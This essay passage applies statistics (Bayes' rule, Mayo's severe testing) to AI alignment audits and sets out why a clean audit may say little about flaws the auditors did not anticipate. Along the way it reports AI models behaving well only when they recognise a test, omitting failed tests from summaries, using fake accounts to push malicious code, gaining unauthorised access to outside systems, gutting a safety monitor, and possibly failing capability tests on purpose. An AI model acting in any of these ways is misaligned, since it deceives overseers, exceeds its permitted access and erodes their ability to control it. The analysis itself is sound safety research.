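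The teams register ten candidates with a threshold of 0.005 for each, and reserve some places for ideas that only one team had. For the summaries, they predict that X will still omit failed tests more often than Y without a word limit. If the limit were the whole explanation, the difference should disappear. The prompt writer produces 200 new tasks without the limit, and both models attempt all of them. The analyst tests the code on shuffled labels while the readers mark each summary.

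The readers also guess which model wrote each summary. If they are right much more often than half the time, they can recognize the models by their styles, and the blinding has failed.

The custodian reveals that X is the new model. X omitted failed tests in 40 of 200 sessions (20%), and Y in 16 of 200 (8%). A standard comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.0005, well below the threshold. The evaluator can report that the new model leaves out failed tests more often on tasks like these, and that the word limit does not explain the difference. Another experiment would be needed to tell whether the model is concealing the failures or has merely learned to write cheerful summaries, perhaps one that steers the model with a feature active during the omissions.

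The report lists the grader file separately, as something the outside team found while exploring. If the developer redacts the layer at which the team found the feature, the evaluator notes the redaction and says whether the conclusion depends on it.

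## What it means when an audit finds nothing

The evaluator in the hypothetical audit of a coding assistant had findings to report. If the teams had searched just as carefully but confirmed none of their ten predictions, the developer would probably want to announce that the model had passed. The significance of that result would depend on how likely the audit was to find a dangerous flaw if the model had one.

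Failing to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there, depending on how likely the search was to find it. A glance around a kitchen that reveals no animals is excellent evidence that there is no horse in it, because anyone would notice a horse, but poor evidence that there are no ants, which are easy to miss.

### A clean audit in numbers

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a dangerous flaw. Let $s$ be the audit's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a model without such a flaw. After a clean audit, the probability of a flaw is

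$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numbers that follow are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for any current model. Suppose the prior probability is 10%, the sensitivity 80% and the false-alarm rate 10%. Then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.02}{0.83} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the sensitivity is only 10%, the result is very different:

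$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.90} = 10\%$$

A clean audit lowers the probability that a model is flawed only if the audit flags flawed models more often than sound ones. If it flags both equally often, a clean result provides no information about whether the model is flawed, however long the auditors worked.

Most audits are presumably good at detecting some flaws and bad at detecting others. Call a flaw familiar if it resembles the ones researchers have planted to test the audit, and unfamiliar if it does not. Suppose that each type accounts for half of the 10%, that no model has both, and that the audit's sensitivity is 80% for familiar flaws and 10% for unfamiliar ones. Out of 1,000 models:

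| Type of model | Number audited | Chance of passing | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flaw | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Unfamiliar flaw | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| No dangerous flaw | 900 | 90% | 810 |

In total, 865 models pass, and 55 of them (about 6.4%) have a dangerous flaw. The chance that a model has an unfamiliar flaw is slightly higher among those that pass, at 5.2% (45 in 865) compared with 5% before the audit, because the audit removes most of the models with familiar flaws and leaves those with unfamiliar flaws as a larger share of the rest.

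Repeating the audit would not help much. Even if a long series of independent clean audits ruled out familiar flaws, the chance of an unfamiliar one would still be 50 in 950, or about 5.3%. To get below that, the auditors would need a method that is sensitive to different kinds of flaws.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo offers a standard that does not require a prior probability. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. The data must fit the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. If a method had little chance of finding an existing flaw, Mayo counts a clean result as no evidence, rather than weak evidence, that the flaw is absent.

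How severe a test is depends partly on the claim being tested. The audit in the table is a fairly severe test of the claim that a model has no familiar flaw, because it would have caught 80% of those. It is hardly a test of the claim that the model has no dangerous flaw at all, because an unfamiliar flaw could make that claim false. Auditors can therefore draw a more trustworthy conclusion from a clean result by claiming less.

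Two people can also agree on how severe a test was while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, which is useful in this field. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of how likely a flaw was before the audit. For someone who put that probability at 50% rather than 10%, a clean result from an audit with 80% sensitivity still leaves about an 18% chance of a flaw.

A claim must also be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. Cotra complains that developers' current claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

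The alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked reassuring but were not very severe. The model never misbehaved in them until researchers suppressed features connected with artificial situations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, concludes that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. This conclusion is a little strong, because the model still behaved well in more than nine out of ten cases after the suppression, but the original absence of misbehavior was clearly weaker evidence of alignment than it seemed.

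A clean audit result can slightly raise the probability that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If an audit flags 2% of such models and 10% of sound ones, a clean result raises that probability from 10% to 10.8%.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations, so more tests of the same sort would not show which is right.

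### How well anyone knows the sensitivity

Researchers have to estimate a method's sensitivity from flaws they already know about, and they usually have only a few. In the saboteur game described earlier, Samuel Bowman caught all three saboteurs. A method with a sensitivity of 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time, so catching three out of three is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

An audit with a 10% false-alarm rate needs a sensitivity of about 92% for a clean result to lower the probability of a flaw from the illustrative 10% to 1%. To show that sensitivity with 95% confidence, the audit would have to detect all 36 planted flaws in a test. The best tool in AuditBench led to success in 58% of runs. If an audit had a sensitivity of 58% and the same false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave about a 4.9% probability of a flaw.

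Sensitivity also depends on whether the evidence reaches the auditor, because even a careful reader cannot detect an incident in a transcript it never receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set.

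Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four incidents again is a useful check, much like finding planted flaws. But Anthropic already knew about them, and all four came from tests that one outside partner built, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an undiscovered incident. The initial scan would also have discarded any harmful act that left no sign of internet access. The search is good evidence that there were few other break-ins of this sort, but it was not designed to find much else.

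### Whether sensitivity carries over

If an audit catches 80% of planted flaws, the main reason to expect it to catch unanticipated ones too is that different goals tend to require similar actions. Auditors may never guess a dangerous model's goal, but to do great harm the model would probably have to steal its own weights, insert a backdoor or sabotage someone's work. Researchers can plant all of these behaviors. Bowman could see that a saboteur had emptied a safety monitor's detection functions without needing to know why.

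Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench uses models trained not to confess, whereas developers do not deliberately train ordinary models to hide a particular flaw.

Researchers can partly test whether an audit's sensitivity to known types of flaw carries over to unfamiliar ones. They could develop the audit using ten types of planted flaw, then try it on four types its developers have never heard of. If its sensitivity barely fell, that would be a good reason to expect similar sensitivity to a fifth unfamiliar type.

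But somebody had to think of those four types too, and testing more examples of them won't show how well an audit detects types nobody thought of. Sensitivity to the same flaw can also vary greatly depending on how it was trained into the model, as it did in AuditBench.

Tools can also perform worse than expected on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would generalise better than an ordinary probe to data unlike its training data, because people could interpret what it relied on. This prediction seems to have been mostly false.

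The argument about similar actions is weakest for harm that requires no striking action. A model could give safety researchers slightly worse help across thousands of tasks, and an auditor who read any one answer would see only an ordinary mistake.

Sensitivity probably carries over fairly well to unanticipated goals that a model pursues by familiar means, but poorly to those it pursues by unfamiliar means. An auditor who considers sensitivities of 80% and 10% equally likely should use the average, 45%. With the earlier prior and false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean audit is then 0.055/0.865, again about 6.4%.

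### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Developers already have to make arguments of this kind about real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will use that access to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that could later cause great harm. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2", as of 15 July. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February.

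According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It separates misalignment it has already observed from unknown misalignment, which could be pervasive (present across a wide range of situations) or appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how likely Anthropic would be to stop it.

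Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, for four reasons. It saw none in earlier models trained in similar ways. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to spot. The company also thinks its ordinary training was unlikely to produce a model that misbehaves only after release. Finally, its alignment assessment, which it believes is reliable even when models suspect they are being tested, found nothing of this kind.

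Much of this relies on what the report calls Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A covert capability is the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. Claim 1 effectively means that sensitivity is high. The LessWrong post points out that many of the later arguments treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which is legitimate if Claim 1 is true. But the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment are not independent reasons for confidence, because both lose most of their value if Claim 1 is false.

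Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. According to the LessWrong post, the company also became less confident in its argument from deliberately misaligned models after the attack on Hugging Face. The misbehaviour in that attack arose naturally, and it gave Anthropic reason to doubt what it had inferred from planted flaws.

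### METR's verdict

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of this part of the report. They call the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

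METR's doubt about the methods is essentially Mayo's objection. If the report's conclusion would probably have been "low" even when the risk was higher, that conclusion is poor evidence that the risk was low. METR made minor changes to the review after Anthropic's feedback, but none to its conclusions. Anthropic's best answer is probably its list of limitations, where it concedes that its methods might miss something. Anthropic still calls unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, so the two organisations differ over how much confidence is justified given that possibility.

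METR's argument from limited capabilities has the advantage that it does not require detecting a model's intentions. A model that cannot carry out a long, covert act of sabotage is much less dangerous, whatever its intentions. But establishing what a model cannot do also requires interpreting failures.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had tried to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous evaluations, and METR could not set a limit. But METR also saw the model misread some nuanced instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and information.

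Sabotage might take less ability than automating research, and a model could fail a capability test on purpose. The argument also has to be made again for every more capable model, and Model 2 was already slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 when Anthropic wrote its report.

### What the tools are for

If researchers could explain every part of a network, an audit that found nothing would be strong evidence that the network had no flaws, even unfamiliar ones. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from the goal of complete understanding.

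Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, and understand how training generalises. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so an audit that relies on written reasoning could become less sensitive from one model to the next even if its procedure stays the same. Anthropic describes its interpretability methods as "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning", which is a much weaker claim than saying they can rule them out.

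Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for the real goal. In their view, a proxy is good if success on it should make researchers believe they have moved closer to that goal. Finding planted flaws is a proxy task, and how good a proxy it is depends on whether sensitivity to planted flaws carries over to other flaws, which is disputed.

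They think near-complete reverse engineering of a network is far out of reach for now, though they do not rule it out. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

A partial tool can still provide strong evidence when it flags something but very little when it flags nothing, as in the earlier comparison of an NLA with an oracle.
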